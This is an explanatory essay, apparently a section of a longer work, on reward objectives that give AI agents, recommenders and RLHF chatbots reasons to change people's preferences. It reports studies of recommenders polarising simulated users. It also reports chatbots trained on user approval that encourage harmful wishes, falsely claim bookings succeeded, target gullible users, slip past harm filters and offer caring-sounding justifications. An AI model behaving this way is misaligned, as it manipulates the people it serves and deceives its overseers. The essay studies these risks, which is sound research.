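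A riggable process can even lead an agent to sacrifice reward with certainty, which means following a policy when another is guaranteed to do better by every candidate reward function. Suppose that the child choosing a career also loses 1 point for asking the mother. Asking the father now scores higher by both reward functions, because the answer doesn't change the score that either function gives the episode. The child still asks the mother, because her answer of "banker" leads to a score of $10 - 1 = 9$, while the father's answer of "doctor" leads to a score of 1.

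Armstrong and colleagues prove that the best policy for an unriggable reward-learning process never steers a person in a way they reject both before and after. A process is unriggable if the agent expects to end up with the same average reward function whichever policy it follows. If one policy is certain to score higher than another under every candidate reward function, it also scores higher under any weighted average of them, so the inferior policy can't be optimal.

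They also prove that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions makes the best policy sacrifice reward with certainty. A relabelling replaces the candidate reward functions with others in a way that preserves weighted averages, without changing how the agent picks among them. The proof finds two actions, $a$ and $b$, after which the agent expects to learn different reward functions, and relabels those functions as follows.

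| | Score for $a$ | Score for $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Function learned after $a$ | 1 | 2 |
| Function learned after $b$ | −1 | 0 |

Both functions score $b$ one point higher than $a$. But the agent scores itself by the first function if it takes $a$, which gives 1, and by the second if it takes $b$, which gives 0, so it takes $a$. The pep talk fits this pattern exactly when $H = 1$, where final reward gives steering the changed person's 20 and inaction the original person's 5.

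The theorem implies that nothing in a riggable learning process prevents such a loss, so an agent's good behaviour depends on the particular values its candidate reward functions assign. A given riggable process may not cause a loss with the reward functions it actually has.

Armstrong and colleagues also trained agents on a version of the career example using Q-learning, a trial-and-error learning method. The agent moves around a grid of twelve squares. Money, worth 10 to a banker, lies just north of its starting square, and a stethoscope, worth 1 to a doctor, lies just south. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the score. The mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor". If the mother's answer counts whether or not the agent asks, the agent goes straight to the money and scores 9.9. The standard agent learns to walk to the mother first and then come back for the money, which scores 9.5. Only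 an answer it has received can settle its reward function, so it spends extra turns getting one it could already predict. Going straight to the money would have been better by both reward functions.

When both parents would say "doctor", the standard agent learns not to ask. Without an answer it gives each career equal weight, so it takes the money and scores 4.9 by its own count, but −0.1 by the doctor function. These problems are very small, with only 36 states. They show that a simple learner finds such plans when they are easy to find, which is some evidence that the theorems apply to more than ideal planners, but not evidence about systems that deal with real people.

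Their remedy is to make the reward function depend on what would have happened without the agent. An agent told to maximise whatever reward somebody will write in an envelope an hour from now can write in the envelope itself. Tampering gains it nothing if it is told instead to maximise the reward that somebody would have written had we never switched it on. In the pep talk example, the plans would be scored by the ratings the person would have given if the agent had done nothing. Never steering then scores 50, and the two steering plans score 5 and 45.

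The remedy doesn't help Derek. Without the agent he would have gone on admiring the poet's life from a distance, so an agent that uses those ratings pushes him into that life and keeps him there, as Carroll and colleagues find for an objective of this kind. Armstrong and colleagues add the practical difficulty that a process that lets people correct the reward function while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable, so making it unriggable requires deciding a great deal in advance.

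### Parfit's addictive drug

Real-time reward sums a person's satisfaction at different times. Philosophers have long disputed whether such a sum measures how well a life goes. Parfit (1984) gives a standard argument that it doesn't, using a thought experiment in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*.

Parfit imagines offering to improve your life by injecting you with an addictive drug. From then on, you would wake every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire, the injections and their after-effects would be neither pleasant nor painful, though the desire would become very painful if you didn't satisfy it within an hour. You would always have ample supplies, so this would never happen, and the rest of your day would go on as before. Most people would turn the offer down, and Parfit supposes that anyone he injected anyway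 would always regret it.

This is a benefit under what Parfit calls a summative theory. It gives a positive number to each of a person's satisfied desires and a negative number to each unsatisfied one, in proportion to the desire's strength, and adds them up. Suppose your unmet wish to be free of the drug subtracts 3 points a day, and satisfying your daily craving adds 10. Each day of addiction then leaves you 7 points ahead. Parfit finds it implausible that creating a desire in you and then satisfying it does you any good.

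An obvious repair is to leave out desires that the person would prefer not to have. Parfit rejects this because the theory would then imply that being in agony isn't bad for the person suffering it. That person intensely wants the agony to stop but would prefer not to have this desire, so the theory would leave it out.

He prefers what he calls global theories, which count only preferences about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. You would prefer not to become addicted, and once addicted you would prefer to be cured. Only those preferences count. The morning cravings don't count separately because you already considered them when you formed your view of the addiction.

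A designer could imitate a global theory by asking the person at the end for a single verdict on the whole episode, whereas final reward adds up separate ratings of the steps. The addict's single verdict would be unfavourable, so this objective wouldn't reward giving the drug. But an agent can also change a global preference. Parfit stipulates that the regret survives. If the drug removed the regret as well as creating the craving, the addict would give a favourable verdict.

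In his other argument, Parfit compares fifty superb years with an indefinitely long life that is barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. On a summative theory, the second life is better if it lasts long enough, because the small pleasures eventually add up to more than the finite total of the fifty years. The theorem about Bob-like cases and long horizons relies on the same fact about sums. Parfit thinks the fifty years would be the better life, and expects that he would prefer that life as a whole whichever one he led.

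### What defenders of summing reply

The philosopher Chris Heathwood defends summative theories and thinks that neither argument succeeds. In *An Opinionated Guide to “What Makes Someone’s Life Go Best”* (2020), he first doubts that Parfit has described a possible case. The addict strongly wants the injection and still wants it while knowingly receiving it, yet is supposed to get no pleasure from it. That is hard to imagine, and it conflicts with Parfit's own view that an experience is pleasant if the person wants it while having it. If the injection is pleasant after all, the drug is like something harmless that a friend introduces you to and you come to crave, such as morning coffee, and nobody thinks the friend has harmed you.

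Unlike most coffee drinkers, Parfit's addict still wishes not to be addicted. Heathwood asks why that wish should outweigh stronger desires that the addict satisfies every day. He compares the addict to someone whose severe religious upbringing left them averse to innocent pleasures that they regularly enjoy. It would be best for this person to lose the aversion, but if they can't, they are better off enjoying the pleasures despite it.

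He also finds the idea of a global preference unclear. Someone who wants an injection this morning can consider that injection, which is part of their life, as a whole. A global theory would then have to count the craving, and would lose its advantage over a summative theory.

Heathwood answers the argument from the long, drab life with a series of lives, each twice as long as the one before and about 95% as good at each moment. Every step looks like an improvement, since it nearly doubles the total good in the life. If "better than" is transitive, the last life is better than the first, however drab it is.

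The comparison with coffee is a good reply to Parfit, but it doesn't apply to the pep talks. The addict wants the injection every morning, so a summative theorist can point to a desire that the injection satisfies. The user never wants a pep talk, in either mood, so the only defense of giving them is the extra 20 points.

Heathwood's advice about the religious aversion would also be dangerous if an agent acted on it. He is describing what would be good for the person, but an agent that took the sum as its objective would have a reason to remove any standing objection to its conduct, since the objection would then stop lowering the total.

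Heathwood himself distinguishes what would be better for someone from what they have reason to choose. He imagines an eccentric billionaire who offers you a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to you now. A "complacency pill" would gradually make you want all of them and stop missing your old life, and you would satisfy far more of your desires than you do now. Heathwood believes the new life would be better for him, because he judges each possible life by the desires he would have in it. He would still refuse it, and he doesn't think refusing would be irrational. If that is right, even someone who accepts the summative theory can deny that a higher total entitles an agent to give someone the pill.

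### Putting both judges on one scale

The problem may come from the scale of the ratings. The changed person rates every option 20 points higher than the original person does, but it is unclear why that should count as being better off, since they might just rate more generously. A designer could remove the difference by rescaling each set of ratings so that its worst option scores 0 and its best scores 1.

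This rescaling works in the first example. Both sets of preferences now give inaction 1 and steering 0, so they are identical. Never steering earns $H$ under either objective, and every plan that includes a pep talk earns less. The same rescaling removes the incentive to steer Bob under real-time reward, since turning him into a conspiracy theorist now earns $H - 1$ while inaction earns $H$. Under final reward both plans earn $H$, so there is no steering incentive in the strict sense, because one of the best policies leaves him alone.

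But the result depends on what the 1 stands for. In both examples the agent can provide the option at the top of each scale. People also have preferences that an agent can satisfy only in part. Suppose someone loves live opera and lives far from any opera house. An evening at the opera would get a 1, and the recordings that their assistant can supply get 0.6. The assistant could instead spend one evening, which they would rate at 0, converting them to podcasts, after which it could satisfy them completely. Both scales run from 0 to 1, but real-time reward favours the conversion when

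$$H - 1 > 0.6H$$

which means from $H = 3$. The incentive to steer has returned without any difference in how generously the two judges mark.

Even after the rescaling, steering can score higher than inaction when the person rejects it both before and after. Suppose the original person gives inaction 0.6 and steering 0, while the changed person gives inaction 1 and steering 0.9, so both prefer inaction. Over three steps, inaction earns 1.8 under real-time reward, but steering twice and then stopping earns $0 + 0.9 + 1 = 1.9$.

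A designer could go further and set 1 at the best that the agent can provide. Recordings would then count as fully satisfying the opera lover, so the assistant would have no reason to change their taste. It would also have no reason to find them a ticket if that took effort, because the score would no longer reflect what they were missing. Any scale from 0 to 1 also erases differences in the strength of preferences. A mild liking for podcasts counts as much as a passion for opera when both are fully satisfied. Parfit's summative and global theories both need those differences, because he compares two lives partly by asking in which one the person would have the stronger preferences fulfilled.

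The total depends on where the scale's zero is set as well as on its range. Parfit points out that the choice of unit makes no difference to a sum of satisfied desires, which is true if every desire uses the same unit. But if a satisfied craving counted as 0, the same as having no craving, and only unsatisfied desires counted as losses, the drug would add nothing and only the regret would affect the total. Fulfilling an ambition would then leave no one better off than never having had it, which is hard to accept of somebody who has always wanted to write a novel and does.

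Carroll and colleagues leave open which scale is right. They note that real-time reward makes sense only if ratings can be added over time and compared between a person's different selves, and that philosophers dispute both. They accept adding ratings over time for all the objectives they study, and try to stay neutral on whether ratings can be compared between selves.

Another reply leaves the scale to the person. Someone who knows how the agent will use the ratings could rate steering low enough to prevent it. This is the strategic voting discussed in Bob's case, where it leads to a regress because influenced Bob can respond by raising his own ratings. The pep talks are different, since the two selves want the same thing. The original person still can't manage it alone. With $H = 10$ they would have to rate steering below −135, and 15 points lower for each further step. But if the original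 person lowers steering from 0 to −20 and the changed person lowers it from 20 to 0, real-time reward favours inaction at every horizon. (These figures, like the rescaled ones, are not in Carroll and colleagues' paper.)

Low ratings are less able to prevent steering under final reward, because the agent needs only one pep talk and the changed person's ratings of 25 for the earlier steps add so much to the total. For $H = 10$, the changed person would have to rate that pep talk below −175. A rating that low would be a way of controlling the agent rather than a measure of how much the person minds a pep talk. It would work only if the person understands the agent's objective and horizon, and still cares enough to rate this way after the agent has made them more cheerful.

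## Recommender systems rewarded for engagement over time

Bob and the user who gets pep talks each gave a numerical rating to everything the agent did. A video platform or news feed rarely has such ratings, so its developers usually reward the recommender for engagement, such as clicks, likes or minutes watched. The worry that rewarding engagement leads platforms to change what their users want or believe combines three claims, which need different evidence. The first is that the objective rewards steering users. The second is that a system trained on the objective learns to steer them. The third is that recommendations change what real users want or believe.

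### Why a click is a real-time rating

A recommender trained by reinforcement learning maximises the sum of engagement over many recommendations. As Carroll and colleagues point out, each click reflects the user's preferences when they see the item. The reward for step $t$ is therefore $R_{\theta_t}(e_t)$, and the sum over all steps is real-time reward. Developers adopt this objective just by recording clicks when they happen.

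The resulting data would also make it hard to switch to another objective. The data show only how each user reacted to a video in the state they were in when they saw it, not how they would have reacted in a different state. Once Bob has become a conspiracy theorist, the platform records his enthusiastic reactions to conspiracy videos, but not the −100 that natural Bob would have given each of them.

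The match with real-time reward is only approximate. Carroll and colleagues assume, among other things, that a user's recorded history contains enough information to infer their cognitive state. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) gives an example where it doesn't. Two students have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, one because she is interested in politics and the other because his friends are in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, although the first student is more likely to click on an article about federal politics.

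Clicks also capture objections less well than ratings do. Natural Bob rated conspiracy content at −100, but on a video platform he can only skip it, which earns the recommender zero. Suppose that natural Bob watches one minute of an ordinary video and skips conspiracy videos, while influenced Bob watches ten minutes of a conspiracy video and skips ordinary ones. Over $H$ videos, showing only conspiracy content earns $10(H-1)$ minutes and showing only ordinary content earns $H$. Steering therefore earns more once there are two videos, whereas with ratings it took three. However, a user who dislikes the recommendations enough can leave, and the platform then loses all of that user's later engagement.

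Kasirzadeh and Evans describe the incentive differently from Carroll and colleagues. They say that the reward function of such a system never changes, because a click always earns the same reward. The user's hidden interests are part of the environment, and the recommender can earn more clicks by changing them. Both descriptions imply the same behaviour, but the difference matters for remedies. The previous section described a remedy that scores an agent by what would have happened without it. Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that remedies of this kind assume that the person's true preferences don't affect the states the agent observes. A recommender can't meet this assumption, because it observes the clicks that those preferences produce and couldn't learn anything useful without them.

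They also define the first two claims exactly. User tampering is "learnable" if the recommender can change the user's interests and would increase its expected reward by doing so. A trained recommender "exploits" user tampering if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have learned to recommend under the same training if recommendations had no effect on later preferences. User tampering can be learnable without being exploited, because training may never lead the recommender to the higher-reward policy.

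### Retraining can lengthen the horizon

Many recommenders don't use reinforcement learning. They predict a number for each candidate item and show the item with the highest prediction. This looks short-sighted, and a short horizon can remove the incentive to steer. But the predicted number may itself measure something long-term. Carroll and colleagues give the example of YouTube, which in 2016 chose videos by predicted watch time over the user's whole session. They argue that repeated retraining can turn such a system into a long-horizon one:

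1. A model $\hat{Q}(s, a)$ predicts the long-term metric that will result from recommending item $a$ to a user with history $s$.
2. The system shows the item with the highest prediction.
3. The platform records what happens, retrains the model on the new data and goes back to step 2.

Step 2 improves the policy using the current predictions, and step 3 updates the predictions to fit the improved policy. Alternating the two is a standard way to solve reinforcement learning problems. If the predictions are accurate enough, the system eventually reaches the same policy that reinforcement learning would have found.

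This could happen with Bob's watch times in a session of three videos (the example is not from the paper). Suppose the platform starts by showing only ordinary videos, apart from occasional random experiments. If natural Bob's first video is a conspiracy video, he skips it and becomes influenced. He then skips the next video, which is ordinary, and returns to his natural state, so he watches only the third. The session lasts one minute, compared with three minutes if all the videos are ordinary, so the first retrained system doesn't show natural Bob conspiracy videos. But the experiments have also shown that influenced Bob watches conspiracy videos for ten minutes each, so this system keeps showing them to anyone already influenced.

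In the next round of data, a conspiracy video at the start of a session therefore leads to two more, and the session lasts $0 + 10 + 10 = 20$ minutes. So after the second retraining, the system shows natural Bob the conspiracy video, having only picked the item with the highest predicted number at each stage.

Carroll and colleagues list several factors that may weaken a recommender's ability to influence people. Long-term metrics are hard to predict accurately, and the users and available content keep changing while the platform retrains. Real platforms also filter and reorder the selected items, for instance to add variety. In 2024 they wrote that nobody had yet studied how much these factors weaken the influence. The choice of metric limits it too. They suggest treating the longest period the metric covers as the system's real horizon, so a system that predicts session watch time has no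 incentive to change Bob in a way that would only increase his watch time next month.

The argument therefore extends the first claim to recommenders that seem too short-sighted to steer anyone. It offers some support for the second claim, but only for a system whose predictions become accurate. Bob's example relied heavily on random experiments, without which the platform would have had no data on how Bob behaves once influenced.

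### A simulation in which users adapt to what they are shown

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, tested what a recommender learns when changing users' preferences increases its reward. They used simulated users because nobody can observe a real user's preferences directly.

Each user's preferences are a direction, measured in degrees, and so is each item of content. The closer the two directions, the more the user engages with the item. At each step the recommender offers a selection of items, and the user picks one at random, with a higher chance of picking items they like. The selection also changes what the user expects to see in future. As in a model from economics, the user then adopts somewhat more "convenient" preferences, which the expected content would satisfy better, while trying not to lose too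 much as judged by their current preferences.

All the users' preferences start near 130°. Carroll and colleagues designed the users to choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80° and, especially, near 270°. Predictable users more reliably pick the items that suit them, so a recommender can get more engagement from users with preferences near those angles.

They trained one recommender to maximise immediate engagement and another to maximise engagement over the whole interaction. They then scored the items users chose by the users' preferences at the time, by their initial preferences, and by the preferences they would have developed under random recommendations, which served as an estimate of how users would have changed naturally. They trained the penalised versions of each recommender on all three scores, weighted equally.

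| Items scored by | Short-sighted | Long-horizon | Short-sighted, penalised | Long-horizon, penalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences at the time | 5.71 | 7.49 | 6.20 | 5.28 |
| Initial preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 3.61 | 6.21 |
| Preferences under random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 3.10 | 4.57 |
| Sum (before rounding) | 9.69 | 6.33 | 12.90 | 16.05 |

Long-horizon training raised engagement by 31% by moving users far from where they started and concentrating them in one region of the circle. The items they ended up choosing had slightly negative value under their initial preferences. The short-sighted recommender moved users in the same direction but much less, so a short horizon reduced the steering without preventing it.

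The penalty kept users of the long-horizon recommender much closer to both benchmarks. The penalised recommender also improved on the summed score, which is unsurprising because it was trained to maximise that score. Engagement fell by about 30%, to below the level of the ordinary short-sighted recommender. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, but a company that earns money from engagement might disagree.

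A real platform would also have to estimate preferences from behaviour. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a model on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each, using only the items on offer and the users' choices, and then trained long-horizon recommenders entirely inside that model. On the simulated users themselves, the penalised recommender had a summed score of 15.52 and the unpenalised one 3.36. The model ranked the two correctly but predicted 7.17 for the unpenalised recommender, more than twice the true figure. A platform relying on such a model could identify the worse recommender but badly underestimate how poorly it would score.

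These results are good evidence that an ordinary learning method will produce a recommender that steers users when steering increases its reward. They don't show how often steering increases reward, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a setting in which the recommender would act on that incentive. They also don't show whether real people change in this way, since the simulated users do so by assumption.

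### A recommender that polarises its users first

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulate a different kind of influence. Their recommender shows a user 30 political articles in a row, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and receives a reward for every click. One of the five users, the "strong left" user, starts with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance of clicking on any other article. When a left- or right-wing user sees an article from the opposing side, they become more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a limit of 75%. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this rule on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media increased polarisation, but stress that their version is greatly simplified.

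Steering can clearly pay in this setting. If the recommender shows the strong left user only left-wing articles, it can expect $30 \times 0.4 = 12$ clicks. Suppose it instead takes $n$ right-wing articles to bring the user to the 75% limit, after which the recommender shows only left-wing ones. The expected number of clicks is then

$$0.1n + 0.75(30 - n)$$

which exceeds 12 as long as $n$ is at most 16. (This calculation is not in the paper.)

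The recommender has no information about anybody's opinions. It sees only how many articles from each source it has shown and how many of them the user has clicked on. Kasirzadeh and Evans trained it with Q-learning, the same trial-and-error method that Armstrong and colleagues used for the career example, and then ran 10,000 test episodes with each user. For users on the left, the trained policy has three phases:

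- In roughly the first quarter of the episode, it shows mostly left-wing and centrist articles, and the user's responses reveal which side they are on.
- In the second quarter, it shows mostly right-wing articles, although the user rarely clicks on them.
- In the second half, it shows mostly left-wing articles to a user who is now more likely to click on them.

Users on the right get the same pattern with the political sides reversed. The centrist, whom the simulated articles can't polarise, gets articles that match their initial preferences. The same phases appeared with politically partisan users who were not included in the recommender's training. This is strong evidence that the recommender exploits user tampering as defined, since the right-wing articles in the second phase make little sense except as a way to change the user.

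It is less clear how much the recommender gains by polarising users. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the polarising policy with a simple rule that recommends at random for ten articles and then sticks with the source that got the best response. The rule earned similar rewards. They find this worrying because training repeatedly produced the polarising policy, even though a policy not designed to polarise anyone would have done about as well. The result could also be somewhat reassuring, since a designer who ruled out deliberate polarisation would have lost very little reward. But the random phase includes some articles from the opposing side, so the rule also benefits from a little accidental polarisation.

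Since then, theory has advanced further than evidence about real platforms. In 2024, Carroll and colleagues analysed an objective related to the 2022 penalty, the one that fails Derek by using the preferences he would have had without the agent. They still had no evidence that deployed recommenders discover harmful long-term strategies, but they report that YouTube successfully used longer horizons to reduce clickbait. This suggests that a deployed system can learn from delayed reactions, which it would have to do to steer users over a long period, but it isn't evidence that any system has steered users this way.

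### What happens to people's opinions

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence here on the third claim in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built a YouTube-like video site, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with 8,883 participants in total.

In the first three experiments, participants answered questions about their political attitudes and returned a week later to watch videos about gun control or the minimum wage. Each started with an assigned video and then chose from four recommendations at a time, watching up to five videos in all. Half the participants, chosen at random, got a balanced recommender, which offered two videos from each side. The other half got a slanted one, which offered three videos from the same side as the one they had just watched. Afterwards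 they answered questions about the policy, their hostility to the other party and their trust in the media. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning people to sequences of videos that either stayed at one level of extremity or became more extreme.

The recommendations affected which videos people watched and how long they stayed, but had no detectable polarising effect on their attitudes. Sessions lasted 15 to 30 minutes and averaged 23, according to the University of Pennsylvania's *Naturalistic experiments on YouTube*. Liu and colleagues did find that the assigned first video affected political moderates, so the null result means only that slanting the later recommendations had little further effect.

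These experiments may count against the simulations, since they make it less likely that a few slanted recommendations can change most people's politics. That matters for the first claim as well as the third, because an objective can't reward steering if nothing the recommender does would change the user. But the experiments differ in three important ways from the cases in which steering increases the recommender's reward.

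The sessions were very short. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, the recommender is still mostly inferring the user's politics after five articles. Liu and colleagues say they can't rule out effects from long-term exposure or on small groups of especially susceptible people.

Researchers also fixed the slanted recommender's proportions in advance. It did not test which sequences changed people, and nobody trained it to increase engagement over time. The experiments therefore measured how people respond to one kind of slanted feed, but not whether a trained system would find a more effective one.

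Finally, the experiments tested for changes in political attitudes, whereas a recommender's engagement depends on viewing tastes. Someone could develop a strong appetite for angry videos about gun control without changing their mind about the issue. The experiments also recorded what people chose to watch, but the two groups had different videos to choose from, so a difference in viewing doesn't show a difference in taste.

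Another difficulty is that small effects are hard to detect. Liu, Baum and colleagues (2023) acknowledge this practical limit of academic experiments in *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization*, an earlier version of the same research with three experiments and 7,851 participants. Suppose one session shifts an attitude by a hundredth of a standard deviation. By the usual formula, a researcher comparing two groups would need about 157,000 people in each to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift at the 5% significance level. If none of the effect faded, a hundred such sessions would add up to a full standard deviation, which is a very large change. Real effects probably fade, and people hear plenty about politics from other sources, so this total is an upper bound for a constant effect of that size rather than a prediction.

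Liu and colleagues describe mixed evidence from other experiments. Some found harmful polarisation, other large ones found no effect, and one suggested that shielding people from opposing views could help, because those views provoke a backlash. That backlash fits the rule in Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, where polarisation comes from the opposing articles. Liu and colleagues also describe a longer experiment with more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges towards balanced news changed what people watched but again had no detectable effect on attitudes.

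Much of the research on YouTube measures only what the platform recommends. *YouTube Algorithm Steers People Away From Radical Content* (Brown, 2024) quotes Manoel Ribeiro, a co-author of one such study, as saying that someone who followed the recommendations at random would probably see less radical content than they typically watch. Liu and colleagues, however, cite researchers who audited YouTube with 100,000 automated accounts and argue that it directs right-wing users towards extreme content. Neither finding shows whether anyone's preferences changed. YouTube may recommend extreme videos because users already wanted them, and it may still be shaping people's tastes when it recommends mild videos, if those are what keep them watching.

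Kasirzadeh and Evans, citing earlier work by David Krueger and others, note that a recommender can benefit from a change in its audience in two ways. It can change the preferences of its existing users, or it can attract more people who are easy to recommend things to. Average engagement rises in both cases, but only the first is steering. Proof that a platform's audience had become easier to satisfy would therefore not be enough to show that the recommender had steered its users.

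A direct test would randomly assign users to a recommender trained for the next click or to one trained for months of engagement. Later, both groups would choose from the same random selection of items. If their choices differed, the cause would be their tastes, not the items on offer. The test would take months and need a recommender trained on the platform's own users, so outside researchers could hardly run it without the platform's help.

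## Chatbots trained on their users' ratings

Chatbot developers can collect feedback that is closer to Bob's ratings than a video platform's clicks are. They train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and on the judgements of people paid to compare answers. Both groups read an answer before judging it, so the answer may already have changed how they judge.

### From a rating to a reward

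The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It starts with a large language model, which has learned from a vast amount of text to write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

1. Raters read two or more answers to the same prompt and say which they prefer.
2. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict these choices. It can then give a number to any answer.
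3. The language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely.

Human ratings are no longer the only source of reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a mix of reward signals for whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

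### An episode as long as one answer

Carroll and colleagues compare RLHF to final reward by treating each token as one step and the reading of an answer as the episode. A rater starts in cognitive state $\theta_0$. Each token can change that state, and the rater scores the whole answer from their final state, $\theta_H$, so the answer has already influenced the person scoring it. The rater then chooses the answer with the higher score. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this is one way to understand why RLHF can teach a model to win raters over by flattering them, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

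They concede that the comparison stretches the idea of a changing preference, since only the rater's opinion of one answer relative to others changes. The comparison also assumes that raters return to the same $\theta_0$ before reading each answer, but someone who has just read one answer has it in mind when they read the next.

A paid rater is usually not the user in the conversation. In that case, training rewards the model for influencing the rater, and any influence on users is a by-product.

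Which objective RLHF resembles also depends on what counts as a step.

| What people rate | One step is | Closest objective |
|---|---|---|
| A single answer | a token | Final reward |
| A single answer | a turn in the conversation | A one-step objective |
| Every answer, as it arrives | a turn in the conversation | Real-time reward |
| The whole conversation, at its end | a turn in the conversation | Final reward |

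Carroll and colleagues say that, for the one-step objective, the rating could reflect the person's state before or after the answer. The choice matters, as in Bob's one-step episode, where only a rating from his later state favoured the conspiracy video. A user who clicks a rating button below a finished answer seems to be giving the later judgement.

Real training data also mix ratings from many people in many states, and no single objective describes the mixture exactly. Carroll and colleagues still expect training on the mixture to create incentives for influence, because an unplanned mixture would give each state the right weight only by coincidence.

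### Pleasing a rater and changing one

An answer can get a high rating either by giving the rater something they already wanted or by steering, which means changing how the rater judges. Suppose Erin and Frank have each missed a friend's wedding and ask a chatbot whether that was wrong. The invented ratings below show how each would rate a candid answer and a flattering one, first from a description and then after reading them.

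| | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| Erin, beforehand | 6 | 8 |
| Erin, after reading | 6 | 8 |
| Frank, beforehand | 6 | 4 |
| Frank, after reading | 6 | 8 |

Erin enjoys flattery and would say so. Frank wants an honest opinion, but once he reads that he did nothing wrong, he believes it and thinks the answer is excellent. The developers record only the ratings people give after reading, which are the same for both users, so training pushes the model to flatter both. Scoring answers by what people wanted beforehand would remove the reward for flattering Frank, but not for flattering Erin.

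Pleasing someone can also become steering if it puts them in a mood to rate the next few answers more generously, as the pep talks did. A chatbot that deceives a user by falsely claiming to have booked a flight also steers them, but by changing what they believe. The user still wants a flight and will withdraw their approval when they find out, whereas Frank may never withdraw his.

### Training on simulated users

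In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what a chatbot learns when its reward is a thumbs up from the user. Other language models played the users in four settings.

| Setting | What tends to earn approval | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as returning to drugs | To encourage the wish |
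| Booking a trip with a faulty tool | Not mentioning the error | To claim success, or to talk the user out of booking |
| Advice about a risky action, such as trying smoking | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly, however extreme the view |

The main model Williams and colleagues trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already had safety training. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from single answers labelled good or bad rather than from pairs of answers. In each round, the chatbot talked to simulated users and received ratings. Especially high ratings became thumbs up, especially low ones became thumbs down, and KTO adjusted the model to fit these labels. The rounds continued until the ratings stopped rising.

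Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme. This surprised Williams and colleagues, because the model behaved well at the start, except in some of its advice on risky actions, and the method discovers new behaviour only through random variation in the answers. The chatbot could improve its score gradually, unlike a recommender that must show Bob fifty conspiracy videos in a row to convert him. Williams and colleagues suggest that KTO is good at picking out subtle changes in harmless answers that raise the rating, and can then build on them in later rounds.

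Most of what the chatbot learned does not change what people want. In the therapy and political settings, it learns to provide the support or agreement that users already want. In the booking setting, it mainly deceives them. The advice setting comes closest to the pep talks. The users are undecided, the chatbot makes them more likely to take the risky action, and those who take it enjoy it and tend to rate the chatbot's later answers more highly. But Williams and colleagues built that reaction into the simulated users, and they call this setup unrealistic.

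### Why a few susceptible users are enough

Many people would give a thumbs down to a therapist who encouraged them to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mixed population. Only some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful behaviour could win their approval. Their background descriptions suggested that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other users' descriptions suggested that they were independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage those users' harmful wishes while giving everyone else appropriate advice. The result did not depend on telling the model that these users were gullible.

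Some invented approval rates show why the size of the group matters so little.

| | Thumbs up for encouragement | Thumbs up for sensible advice |
|---|---|---|
| Gameable users (2%) | 90% | 30% |
| Other users (98%) | 10% | 80% |

A chatbot that gives everyone sensible advice gets a thumbs up in $0.98 \times 80 + 0.02 \times 30 = 79.0\%$ of conversations. One that encourages everyone gets 11.6%. One that identifies the gameable users and encourages only them gets $0.98 \times 80 + 0.02 \times 90 = 80.2\%$. If the chatbot couldn't tell users apart, encouraging everyone would score higher than giving everyone sensible advice only if more than 54% of users were gameable. With a reliable cue, targeting gets the best score however small the gameable group is, although a very small group gives the model few examples to learn from.

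Targeting is hard to notice in these numbers because approval rises by 1.2 percentage points, which a developer could easily take for a modest improvement. The numbers also suggest one advantage of paid raters over users. The model usually has no information about the individual rater, so it can't give harmful answers only to those who will reward them.

### Safeguards that moved the problem

Williams and colleagues first tried mixing ordinary safety training into every round. This did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data.

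The researchers then had another model, GPT-4o-mini, remove harmful conversations before each round of training. They tried a general instruction to look for harm, a list of written principles, and a five-point harm scale with a strict cut-off. A fourth version used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often helped, but no version was clearly the best. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming success, but the chatbot learned to discourage users from booking instead, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The filter was less likely to catch this. In the therapy and political settings, the filter flagged most of the harmful conversations, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from borderline ones that passed.

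Standard tests for sycophancy (excessive agreement or flattery) and toxic language often showed no change after the harmful training. When only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot's scores matched those of the original model. Adding safety data to the training improved the scores, but the chatbot still encouraged harmful wishes in the therapy setting. General tests rarely include the cues that trigger the behaviour, so Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting conversations similar to those used in training.

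The researchers also asked a trained chatbot to write out its reasoning before it answered. It almost always justified its harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being, although its training had not included any written reasoning. Such reasoning may not reflect what produced the answer, so it can't establish that the chatbot intended to manipulate anyone. But it shows that a chatbot trained on ratings can produce a caring justification for behavior its training rewarded, so developers should give such justifications little weight.

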